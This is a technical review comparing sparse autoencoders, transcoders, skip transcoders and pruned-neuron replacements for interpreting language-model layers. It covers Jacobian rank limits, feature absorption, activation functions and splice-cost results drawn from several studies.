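A transcoder can match a layer's output exactly and still have the wrong Jacobian. Suppose a layer computes y = (3x₁, 2x₂, x₃), and a transcoder has two active features. The first has activation x₁ and decoder vector (3, 0, 1), and the second has activation x₂ and decoder vector (0, 2, 0).

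| Input | Output of the layer | Output of the transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| (2, 1, 1) | (6, 2, 1) | (6, 2, 2) |
| (1, 2, 1) | (3, 4, 1) | (3, 4, 1) |
| (1, 1, 2) | (3, 2, 2) | (3, 2, 1) |

The transcoder produces the third output from the first input, which works only on text where x₁ and x₃ are equal. The layer's Jacobian has the entries 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The best rank-two matrix keeps the 3 and the 2 and drops the 1. This leaves a squared error of 1 out of 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, or about 7%, and no training method can get below that with two active features.

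The rank bound applies to each unit, but it doesn't directly worsen performance when a transcoder replaces a single layer. The splicing test gives the transcoder the original inputs and checks only its outputs, so it doesn't detect a wrong Jacobian if the outputs are right. The Jacobian matters more when the inputs change, for example because a researcher has perturbed the model or replaced earlier layers. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues), the Anthropic post that introduced MOLTs, cites the rank bound to explain why MOLTs match the original Jacobian better than transcoders do.

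The Jacobian of a skip transcoder can exceed the rank bound, because the matrix S adds a term that can have full rank. But this term is the same on every token, so the Jacobians at two tokens can differ only by a matrix of rank 2K or less. Paulo and colleagues found that the skip connection improved the approximation without lowering interpretability scores, which suggests that some of what a plain transcoder misses is the same on every token.

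Part of the missing response may be a by-product of superposition and not worth recovering, as Olah (2025) suggests in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. Suppose the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other features. When the feature is active, the Jacobian should have one large singular value (the strength of its response in one direction) for that feature, and nine small ones for the other things those neurons represent. An explanation of the feature should leave out the nine small ones. Olah presents this as a naive intuition in an informal note, so it doesn't deserve much weight yet. If it is right, a low-rank Jacobian is partly desirable, and the main question is whether the discarded singular values are small.

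### Addition as a lookup table

A transcoder can respond to a larger change in the input by switching to different features, which lets it approximate a smooth function in many small steps, each with its own features. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders "shatter" the model's computation in this way. In their main example, addition, they found transcoder features for individual facts such as "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)", meaning that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Covering every ordered pair of final digits would take 100 such cases.

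Lindsey and colleagues point to other work suggesting that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can do the arithmetic. Suppose a model places the digit a on a circle at an angle of 36a degrees. Adding b rotates it by 36b degrees. The digit 6 is at 216°, and adding 9 rotates it by 324° to 540°, equivalent to 180°, the position of 5. A rotation is a linear map, so ten rotations, one for each value of b, cover all 100 sums.

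The lookup table and the rotations are equally sparse in this example, since each needs one active unit per sum, and both get every answer right. But for the last two digits, the table has to store 10,000 units, while the rotations need only 100. Shattering therefore loses information only when the dictionary has too few units. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to happen in practice. They think capturing all of a model's computation with transcoders would probably take an "astronomical number of features", with many more parameters than the model itself.

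They have little evidence for this at scale. On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error of their transcoders seemed to level off as the number of features approached 10 million. This fits the argument, but they acknowledge that poor tuning might be the reason. They also don't measure how much of the error comes from shattered computations. Addition may be an unusually favourable example, because it has a short formula. No formula gives the capital of a country from its name, so a lookup table may be the best description of how a model recalls capitals.

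Lookup features can also arise when vectors are exactly the right unit, as Olah showed with a toy layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two ordinary features per input do this perfectly:

|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs found almost exactly this solution. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that fires on p and writes p, and it rotated the three ordinary features so that they did not fire on p. One active feature replaced three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The original layer does not treat p specially, so the new feature misdescribes the layer. Each of the layer's outputs depends only on its own input, while in the transcoder the three inputs jointly drive all three outputs.

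Whether such features formed depended on the product of two things, how often p recurred and how strong the sparsity penalty was. Olah then added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, which he estimated cheaply from random directions v:

E_v ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

This removed the memorising feature, though the ordinary ones remained slightly rotated. Training caused the problem in this example, and changing the training largely fixed it. Some of the arithmetic features in real transcoders could have the same cause, since certain sums are common in text. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related problem in a Boolean toy model, where cross-layer transcoders replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same behaviour.

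### Features with more than one dimension

A unit that writes a single vector would also be a poor fit if models use features that have several dimensions. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites earlier findings of circular representations in Mistral and Llama models, and of "onion-like" features, found in synthetic recurrent networks, that do not fit in any linear subspace.

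Three decoder vectors 120° apart can reproduce every point on a circle exactly if two can be active at once. If only one can be active, the dictionary needs many more vectors to come close. Ten evenly spaced vectors leave up to 9.5% of the squared length unexplained, and 100 leave up to 0.1%. In general, d + 1 vectors can reproduce a d-dimensional feature, with up to d active at once, while a single matrix could carry the whole feature as one unit.

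So a multi-dimensional feature uses some of the K active units, and error appears when K is too small. This is a real disadvantage of vectors, although counting active units makes matrices look simpler than they are. Olah treats it as a question of simplicity. If many discrete features accurately approximate a curved or multi-dimensional one, the description is harder to understand but not misleading. Onion-like features are a bigger problem because no small set of directions contains them, but they were found in toy networks, and we don't know how common they are in language models.

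### What the error consists of

If the lost information were only noise, no unit could be expected to recover it. Engels and colleagues tested this on SAEs from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, using about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a matrix B to predict each SAE's error from the original activation:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx

They fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A similar linear prediction usually explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger and smaller SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens. B's predictions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, so correcting for shrinkage could not account for B's success.

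Engels and colleagues call the part of the SAE error that B could not predict "nonlinear error". In the middle layers they studied most closely, it stayed at about the same share of the activation's variance as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, but fell when more features were active. In some other layers it also fell somewhat with dictionary size, though there were too few SAEs to be sure. The plateau in the middle layers fits the scaling curves of Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who needed a constant term to describe how SAE error falls with size.

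Engels and colleagues interpret the error as a sum of three parts:

error = absent features + dense component + introduced error

Absent features are features the dictionary has no room for, so a larger dictionary would capture them. The dense component is anything in the activation that is not a sparse sum of directions, so no sparse set of vectors can represent it. Introduced error comes from features that the SAE has learned with slightly wrong directions or strengths. The researchers think absent features and the dense component make up most of the linearly predictable error, and introduced error makes up most of the nonlinear error.

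To check this interpretation, they used SAE reconstructions as artificial activations, because they knew exactly which features the reconstructions contained. They added random noise either to the artificial activation, to imitate a dense component, or to the SAE's reconstruction of it, to imitate introduced error. Their estimates of the two amounts of noise correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. The method failed on sums of random vectors, so it depends on the artificial activations resembling real ones.

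Three further experiments examined the nonlinear error more closely:

- New SAEs trained on each part of the error left 59% of the nonlinear part unexplained and 54% of the linear part, and the features from the nonlinear part scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability.
- When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the language model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part, so the nonlinear error does ordinary damage.
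- A slower search for the best features to activate, with the decoder vectors unchanged, lowered the total fraction of variance unexplained by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost the same.

The last result counts somewhat against the idea that the nonlinear error is introduced error. If the encoder often chose the wrong features or strengths, a better search should have helped more. Perhaps the decoder vectors are wrong, or perhaps no choice of K vectors from such a dictionary can do much better. Engels and colleagues don't separate these possibilities. The plateau they found is the best evidence here for a limit that more features alone won't overcome, but that limit applies to a fixed number of active vectors. The result doesn't show that the same number of active matrices would avoid it.

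### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that replacing a GPT-2 activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point the same distance from the original. SAE errors therefore seemed unusually harmful for their size. If they were, this would suggest a serious flaw in how SAEs represent activations.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the experiment on about two million tokens and confirmed the result, but argued that the comparison was unfair. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, but a model's activations vary far more in some directions than in others. A random error therefore falls largely in directions where the activations vary little.

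Lee and Heimersheim built two fairer kinds of random error: the difference between two real activations from other text, and the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They scaled both to the length of the SAE error. The KL divergence was now generally much closer to that of the SAE reconstruction, and in layer 6 it was nearly the same for SAEs with a range of sparsities. The match was worse in some other layers, and they couldn't explain why.

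This correction removes most of the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful. They seem to be about as harmful as other errors of the same size in directions the model uses. If so, the SAE is still losing content the model uses, but there is no particular reason to think the vector unit is the cause.

There may be a separate problem in how features combine. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations built from SAE features. Giving them realistic statistics and geometry made them behave more like real activations, but they still lacked the plateaus on which real activations sit, where small perturbations barely change the model's output. Real activations are therefore more than an arbitrary collection of SAE features, though the difference could be because the experimenters missed some rule about which features occur together.

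### Feature splitting and absorption

Lindsey and colleagues say shattering can cause two more problems, feature splitting and feature absorption. In splitting, a feature of a small SAE becomes several narrower features in a larger one. For example, a feature for animals might become separate features for elephants, lizards and cats. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger SAEs learned both finer versions of a smaller SAE's features and new features.

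In absorption, a narrow feature replaces a general one on some of the inputs where the general one should be active. Let the vector a stand for "animal", and let a perpendicular vector e stand for what is particular to elephants. Text about elephants produces the activation a + e, and text about other animals produces a. A dictionary containing a and e needs two active features for text about elephants, while a dictionary containing a and a + e needs only one and is just as accurate. Training for sparsity therefore favours the second dictionary, but its "animal" feature is inactive on text about elephants, so a researcher who used that feature to detect animals would miss all of that text.

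Absorption makes features harder to interpret without necessarily increasing the performance lost when the dictionary is spliced into the model. It can even reduce that loss by freeing an active feature to represent something else. Splitting can increase the loss because the narrower features take up room in the dictionary. Neither problem is clearly specific to units that write a single vector. Limiting how many matrices can be active in a layer also encourages absorption, since one "elephant" matrix could also perform the function of a general "animal" matrix. Changing the unit might reduce splitting where a single linear map replaces many lookup features, as in the addition example, but it would not remove the incentive for absorption.

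Experiments with known features give better evidence about which errors come from training alone. In the story model of Korznikov and colleagues, the SAE had as many features as there were true vectors, so it could have represented them perfectly. But the average cosine similarity between its features and the true vectors stayed between 0.365 and 0.469 in every configuration they tried. A single vector was the correct unit and the dictionary was large enough, so the failure must have come from the training task or the optimisation.

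*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect some failures of this kind. It finds that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features, because features that share dimensions with others shrink or disappear. In one example, the SAE recovers features with true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 as 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The first feature keeps its strength because it has a dimension to itself, so it wrongly appears to be the strongest.

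Good reconstruction doesn't rule out such mistakes, as Delisle and Tan proved in a very simple case. They considered activations that all lie along one direction v, an extreme version of the concentration that massive activations cause. An SAE with two active features can reproduce these exactly by using two vectors that both lean away from v, in opposite directions, so that their unwanted parts cancel:

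(v cos θ + u sin θ) + (v cos θ − u sin θ) = 2v cos θ

Here u can be any direction perpendicular to v, so infinitely many SAEs have zero error. The active decoder vectors of one can be almost perpendicular to those of another.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how much an SAE's recovery of features depends on the details of training. Its synthetic data contained 3,200 known features, all equally common in the simplest setting. In that setting, a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features. A TopK SAE, which has the same kind of unit but limits the number for each token separately, recovered 99.9%. Testing only BatchTopK could therefore have wrongly suggested that single vectors cannot describe this data. When some features were more common than others, TopK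 recovered 43% and the three other designs tested recovered between 7% and 9%, with the reconstruction objective favouring the most frequent features.

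## Ways to lower the cost without changing the unit

Part of the splice cost comes from how researchers build and train sparse networks, rather than from giving each feature a single output vector. They can try to reduce this part by changing the activation function, the rule that divides active features among tokens and layers, the training objective, or the input. After any of these changes, the sparse part of the approximation is still a weighted sum of a few fixed vectors. Fair comparisons need an equal L0, because activating more features usually lowers the cost by itself.

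### Activation functions

The activation function turns h, the encoder's raw score for a feature on a token, into the activation z. Besides TopK and ReLU with an L1 penalty, both described earlier, there are three main designs.

- A Gated SAE decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, so the L1 penalty need not shrink the strength.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold θ for each feature. It sets z to h above the threshold and to 0 below it, so z jumps straight from 0 to θ.
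- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the nK largest scores in a batch of n tokens, so some tokens get more than K features and others fewer.

Yin and colleagues let training choose the shape of the function. Their Rational SAE computes

z = C_out × max(0, P(h / C_in) / Q(h / C_in))

where P and Q are polynomials of degree 9 and 8, and C_in and C_out are scales. Q never falls below 1, so the ratio cannot blow up. All features share the same function, which adds only 20 numbers to the SAE. The researchers took existing SAEs, made the new function imitate the old one, and then trained the whole network further while holding L0 within 2% of its original value. They tested the results on the residual stream of three models.

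| Model and layer | Original function | L0 | Splice cost before (nats) | Splice cost after (nats) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 6 | ReLU | 51 | 0.142 | 0.101 | 29% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 6 | TopK | 32 | 0.114 | 0.096 | 16% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | ReLU | 501 | 0.114 | 0.018 | 84% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | JumpReLU | 314 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | TopK | 640 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 30% |
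| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | ReLU | 1,272 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 48% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | 712 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | TopK | 640 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0% |

The large gains are on ReLU SAEs, where the learned function developed a smooth jump near zero, which is the right correction for shrinkage. In the earlier one-feature example, the L1 penalty reduced a true strength of 4 to 3.5. It would subtract the same 0.5 from any larger strength, so adding 0.5 to every active feature would restore the true strengths.

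Extra training explains only a little of the improvement. Further training with the old function lowered the splice cost of another ReLU SAE on Pythia-160M, with an L0 of about 122, from 0.404 to 0.358 nats. Training the function as well lowered it to 0.187. The function's shape therefore accounted for about two fifths of this SAE's original splice cost. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs of the same size, with an L0 of 155 to 160, started at 0.116 and 0.125 nats. The new function made no difference to the JumpReLU SAE and lowered the TopK SAE's splice cost to 0.105.

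The gains also shrink as SAEs get sparser. For TopK SAEs with 4,096 features on Pythia-160M, the rational function removed 30% of the splice cost at an L0 of 640 but only 1.2% at an L0 of 20. An L0 of 640 is hardly sparse for this model, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Yin and colleagues upgraded 51 SAEs for the model and compared each with its original on reconstruction error, splice cost and loss recovered. The rational version was better in 116 of the 153 comparisons, tied in 26 and worse in 11, and all 11 were at an L0 of 40 or less. Replacing ReLU with any of the newer functions is clearly worthwhile, but a TopK SAE sparse enough to interpret has little more to gain from changing its activation function.

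### Dividing the active features among tokens and layers

*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of active features vary by token, depending on the scores. Its SAE uses a function called sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero. It chooses τ separately for each token so that the activations add up to 1. For scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1, τ is 0.55 and the activations are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. If the first score were 2.5, τ would be 1.5, and only the first feature would be active. A token therefore uses more features when several match it about equally well than when one is clearly the best match.

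On GPT-2 with 3,072 features, the Sparsemax SAE had a normalised error of 0.008 on WikiText-103, compared with 0.024 for TopK. Splicing the SAEs into the model changed its cross-entropy by 0.11 nats for sparsemax and 0.90 for TopK. These figures are weak evidence for sparsemax. The dictionaries were the same size, but the Sparsemax SAE could have a lower error simply because it activates more features. The baselines also look poorly trained. When Wang and colleagues doubled the dictionary to 6,144 features, the change in cross-entropy grew to 2.2 nats for sparsemax and 4.6 for TopK, although a larger dictionary can represent everything a smaller one can. Delisle and Tan's TopK SAE, also with 3,072 features, raised GPT-2's cross-entropy by only 0.081 nats on text from the same collection, though it was spliced in two layers earlier.

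A cross-layer transcoder can also divide its features among layers. In the Cross-Layer TopK method of Zhuo and colleagues, all the features in Qwen3-8B's 36 layers compete for 360 places on each token. The score of a feature is

max(h, 0) × (length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end)

which measures how much the feature would write to its own layer and all later ones. The method keeps the 360 features with the highest scores, wherever they are. With the ordinary method, Per-Layer TopK, each layer has exactly ten.

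Cross-Layer TopK gave 12 to 14 features to most of layers 10 to 22, where reconstruction is hardest, and on average fewer than one to the last layer. The last layers can work with so few because features from earlier layers also write to them. Reconstruction improved in 27 layers and got worse in the last nine, by up to 2.2 percentage points. Average FVU across the layers fell from 27.64% to 27.07%.

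This is a small gain. FVU falls by about 9% for each doubling of the active features, as noted earlier, so Per-Layer TopK could achieve the same improvement with roughly 17% more active features. Circuit tracing benefited somewhat more, with the replacement score rising from 0.577 to 0.617.

Two alternatives did worse. The transcoder mentioned earlier with an FVU of 32% used JumpReLU, and 41% of its features had stopped firing. A version of BatchTopK that shared the budget across layers and tokens had an FVU of 26.98% in training but 29.04% in use. BatchTopK needs fixed thresholds after training because its selection would otherwise depend on the other tokens in the batch. Zhuo and colleagues estimated each feature's threshold from batches in which that feature had fired. This made the thresholds too high and left only 289 features active on an average token.

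### Training on the model's output

In end-to-end training, researchers insert the SAE into the model and train it to reduce the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the SAE inserted. Unlike reconstruction error, this objective reflects which directions the later layers depend on.

Training an SAE to preserve the model's final predictions is slow, because every training step has to run through the later layers and back. The SAE could also learn to pass on a vector quite unlike the original activation, as long as the final predictions matched, and its features would then not describe that activation. Keeping reconstruction error in the objective limits this second problem.

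To reduce training compute, Adam Karvonen proposed in 2025 to train on reconstruction alone and add the KL term only in a short final stage. According to Deshpande's *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), this can recover much of the benefit of full end-to-end training. If so, many of the flaws of reconstruction training are easy to correct without changing the dictionary size or the kind of feature.

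Deshpande tested a different objective, which doesn't use the later layers. Suppose a researcher fits one linear readout to the original activations and another to the SAE's reconstructions, both to predict the same quantity. The objective penalises disagreement between the two readouts' predictions, averaged over many random quantities, in addition to the usual reconstruction error. In three pairs of SAEs trained on GPT-2 with about 31 active features, it reduced this disagreement by 10.6% to 11.4% with almost no change in reconstruction error.

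The benefit for the model's predictions was much smaller. KL divergence on ordinary text fell by 1% to 3%, but on a test where GPT-2 has to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the ordinary SAE. SAEs with the same reconstruction error can therefore affect the model's behaviour differently, but keeping information linearly readable doesn't ensure that the original model can use it.

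### Adapting the model to the SAE

Instead of changing the SAE, researchers can adjust the language model around it. Low-rank adaptation replaces a weight matrix W in the model with

W + BA

where B has r columns and A has r rows, and r is small. Training changes only A and B. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 with r = 8, these contain 30,720 numbers, about 1.3% as many as W. With the SAE in place and its weights fixed, training on next-token prediction (or on KL divergence from the original model) teaches the other layers to work with the SAE's reconstructions.

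Low-rank adaptation can remove the part of the performance drop that arises because later layers receive slightly unfamiliar inputs. The improvement is hard to interpret, because when the SAE replaces an MLP output, the adapted layers might recompute the missing information from the rest of the residual stream. The loss would then fall even though the features explained no more than before. The adapted model is also a different model, so someone who wants to know why the original refused a request would have to show that the adapted one refuses for the same reasons. Low-rank adaptation is therefore more useful for running a model with an SAE inside it than for explaining the unmodified model.

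### From SAEs to skip transcoders

A transcoder has a harder task than an SAE because it is not given the vector it has to produce. Its advantages for tracing circuits could therefore have come with a larger loss of performance when it is spliced into the model.

Dunefsky and colleagues found that, at a given sparsity, transcoders reduced model performance no more than SAEs did in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. The advantage of transcoders seemed to grow with model size. However, the researchers chose a learning rate that suited transcoders and used it for both, so SAEs might have done as well with better tuning.

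They also examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. The SAE was trained on the MLP's inputs. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, a difference that could easily be chance. But 16 of the 38 SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the 41 transcoder features.

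Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison with TopK and added the skip transcoder. They trained each network on 8 billion tokens and measured the splice cost as a percentage increase in cross-entropy. To score interpretability, they had the language model Llama 3.1 70B write a description of each feature and use it to guess which passages activate the feature. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

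| Model | K | SAE cost | Transcoder cost | Skip transcoder cost | SAE score | Transcoder score | Skip transcoder score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% | 72.7% | – | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% | 71.7% | – | 79.4% |
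| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% | 75.8% | – | 79.6% |

At equal K, the skip transcoder's performance cost was 12% to 67% lower than the SAE's, and its features were easier to describe in every model. The plain transcoder also had more interpretable features than the SAE, but its performance cost was higher. That higher cost disagrees with Dunefsky and colleagues' result. Training problems may be part of the reason, since the plain transcoder's cost rose when K doubled from 32 to 64, even though a transcoder with 64 active features can do anything that one with 32 can.

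In Pythia-160M, the skip connection adds roughly 1% to the size of the transcoder. Its matrix S has about 590,000 entries, while the encoder and decoder vectors of 32,768 features have about 50 million. Adding the skip connection lowered the transcoder's performance cost by 41% at K = 32 and by 60% at K = 64. Comparing S with the best linear approximation of the layer, as Paulo and colleagues suggest, would test whether this gain comes from the linear part of the MLP.

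Part of the improvement comes from the dense matrix S rather than from the sparse features. The interpretability scores cover only the features, not S. An explanation that lists the 32 active features on a token omits S's contribution, which could be large.

### A test with known features

In ordinary models, nobody knows the true features, so a lower splice cost might come from features that are useful but wrong. In the story model of Korznikov and colleagues, the true features are known, and the transcoder beat the SAE on both reconstruction error and recovery of the true vectors. Both networks had eight features active at a time, the same number as the MLP layer under study.

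The transcoder's average cosine similarity with the true vectors was 52.6% higher than the SAE's. The averages correspond to angles of about 45° for the transcoder and 62° for the SAE, compared with about 76° (a cosine similarity of about 0.24) for random vectors. The transcoder's vectors were therefore much closer to the true ones than the SAE's, but still far from them.

The transcoder's lead was at least as large in settings that did not match the layer. It scored 0.661 to the SAE's 0.378 with four active features, and 0.701 to 0.411 with BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues argue that an SAE can reconstruct a layer's outputs well using vectors unrelated to how the layer computes them. They argue that a transcoder has less freedom to use such vectors because it has to produce the right output from the layer's input.

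That freedom remains, however. The transcoder reproduced the layer's output with only 1% error, while its vectors were on average about 45° off the true ones. Rarely active neurons may explain some of this, because errors in their vectors barely affect the total. Even so, a low error doesn't prove that a transcoder has found the right features.

The ranking in this test is also the reverse of the one for plain transcoders in Pythia-160M, probably because the story model's MLP is sparse, so a sparse network can compute the same function. A sparse network can only approximate a dense MLP, and the SAE may then benefit more from taking the MLP's output as its input. The test supports using transcoders to find sparse features where they exist, but it doesn't predict how much performance an ordinary model would lose.

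### The cost that remains

For a single MLP, the skip transcoder performs best among these methods, but with 32 active features it still raises cross-entropy by 0.43% to 1.00%. In a model with a cross-entropy of 3 nats per token, this is an increase of 0.013 to 0.030 nats, which raises perplexity by 1.3% to 3%.

The 0.53% increase in cross-entropy comes from replacing a single MLP, and Gemma 2 2B has 26. If replacing each one added 0.53% and the increases summed, cross-entropy would rise by about 14%, or 0.4 nats from a starting point of 3, and perplexity would rise by about half. The true figure could be higher or lower, because errors in different layers interact.

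In the residual stream, where the SAE has to reproduce everything the model passes on, Yin and colleagues' best results on GPT-2 still raise the loss by about 0.1 nats with 32 to 52 active features. Using hundreds of active features can make this increase much smaller, but an explanation with hundreds of parts per token is difficult to use. The improvements from different methods also overlap. For example, TopK and the rational function both correct shrinkage, so an SAE that uses one gains less from the other.

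A layer-level method should therefore be compared with a well-trained skip transcoder on the same layer, with a similar number of parameters. It could beat an L1-trained transcoder merely by avoiding shrinkage, or a plain TopK transcoder merely by adding a dense path, since the matrix S already provides a large improvement without changing the sparse unit. The middle layers of large models are probably the best place to look for a further gain, because about 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 of Qwen3-8B remains unexplained even when Cross-Layer TopK gives those layers extra features.

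## Whether reconstruction error shows what the model has lost

The model may not use all of the 40% of variance that remains unexplained in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, so the loss may be less serious than that figure suggests. Suppose an MLP's output has two parts, one with a variance of 9 that hardly affects the later layers and one with a variance of 1 that determines the next token. An approximation that reproduces only the first part leaves 10% of the variance unexplained but ruins the prediction. Training on reconstruction error would still favour it over an approximation that reproduces only the second part, which leaves 90% unexplained but barely changes the prediction.

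Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report something similar in real language models. They kept only the few dozen most active neurons in each MLP and trained a small correction to the result. The model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, even though the MLP outputs were much less accurate. Each neuron writes a single vector, so this result is direct evidence about whether the single-vector unit causes the performance loss.

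### Earlier tests of neurons

Neurons had seemed a poor choice for a sparse replacement. Ameisen and colleagues tried a range of thresholds, setting all neurons below each one to zero without retraining, and found that transcoders did substantially better on every metric.

Two later studies were more favourable to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, for example by continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the gap between the two verbs' scores, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced the others' activations with their averages. About 200 neurons preserved nearly the whole gap, so the neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of SAE features. Circuits built from individual entries of the MLP outputs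 had to be about 100 times larger. The test covers only four sentence templates, so it is weak evidence about ordinary text.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) applied TopK selection to an MLP's own neurons and compared them with learned features, using SAEBench and human ratings. As the title indicates, the neurons did nearly as well.

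### How the pruned-neuron replacement works

Shabalin and Piotrowski work with gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two input vectors, w_gate and w_up. For an input x, the neuron computes g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x. Its activation is

a = σ(g)u

where σ is here the gate's nonlinear function, and the neuron adds a times its output vector d to the MLP's output. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, so

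a ≈ gu = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)²

A large positive activation requires a large u + g, so the neuron responds to the direction w_up + w_gate. A large negative activation requires a large difference between u and g, so the neuron responds to w_up − w_gate. These two directions are nearly perpendicular in the models studied, so a single neuron can detect two unrelated things, adding a multiple of d for one and subtracting it for the other.

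For this reason, Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, one for each sign. An MLP in Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and therefore 20,480 units, compared with 262,144 features in the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders they tested. On each token, they keep the k units with the largest absolute activations and set the rest to zero. They tested k values of 32, 64 and 128, and recommend around 50 or 60. They select units separately in each layer because typical activations in Qwen 3 grow about tenfold from early to late layers. A single threshold for the whole model would keep too few neurons in the early layers or too many in the late ones.

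The last step passes the pruned output y_k through a trained linear map:

ŷ = W y_k + b

W is a square matrix that starts as the identity. In Gemma 3 4B it has about 6.6 million entries, 8% of the number of weights in the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained these maps on about 164 million tokens to reduce each layer's reconstruction error and the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

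W is dense, but it doesn't turn the neurons into larger units. Multiplying it through gives

W y_k = a₁(Wd₁) + a₂(Wd₂) + …

over the k active neurons. Each one still adds a multiple of a fixed vector, which is now Wd instead of d. The replacement therefore has neuron-level sparsity, as a transcoder does.

### Lower KL divergence with higher error

Without the trained map, pruned neurons performed badly, in agreement with Ameisen and colleagues. On Gemma 3 4B, the KL divergence was high and the FVU was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski think this is probably because Gemma 3 applies a normalisation step after each MLP. This step can restore the pruned output to full length even when it points in the wrong direction. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of c, the squared error is their squared length multiplied by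 2 − 2c, a factor that exceeds 1 when c is below 0.5.

With the map, the KL divergence fell below that of transcoders, but the FVU stayed substantially higher. The same pattern held across the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Shabalin and Piotrowski plot each model's results as curves without listing the values, so the ordering is clearer than the size of the gap.

They also tried adding a skip connection from the MLP's input, like the one in a skip transcoder. This lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence, which is good evidence that some of the variation in MLP outputs matters little to the model's predictions. In the comparison across models, the skip connection even brought the neurons' FVU below the transcoders', although the paper's summary still states that transcoders reconstruct better.

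The paper lists reconstruction errors and KL divergences for transcoders, measured on Gemma 3 4B. The errors are for layer 22, but the KL divergences are large enough that they probably come from replacing every MLP at once.

| Transcoder | Active features | FVU | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 64 | 0.166 | 0.77 |
| TopK, random start | 32 | 0.195 | 1.29 |
| TopK, started from neurons | 32 | 0.209 | 1.16 |
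| TopK, features tied to neurons | 32 | 0.221 | 1.15 |
| Gemma Scope 2, small L0 | 47 | 0.156 | 4.59 |
| Gemma Scope 2, large L0 | 154 | 0.106 | 1.23 |

In the third row, training started with each feature's encoder vector close to a neuron's input direction. In the fourth, a feature could be active only when its assigned neuron was among the most active. Compared with the ordinary transcoder at K = 32, tying features to neurons raised the FVU by 13% and lowered the KL divergence by 11%. The Gemma Scope 2 transcoders reconstruct a differently normalised output, so their FVU isn't comparable with that of the other four.

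Reconstruction error is still informative. It improves along with the KL divergence between the two Gemma Scope 2 transcoders and between the two ordinary TopK ones. Similarly, Delisle and Tan's bypass on Qwen-2.5-7B lowered the content error by 33.9% and also reduced the splice cost. But the two measures can improve by very different amounts. From the smaller Gemma Scope 2 transcoder to the larger one, the FVU falls by about a third and the KL divergence by almost three quarters.

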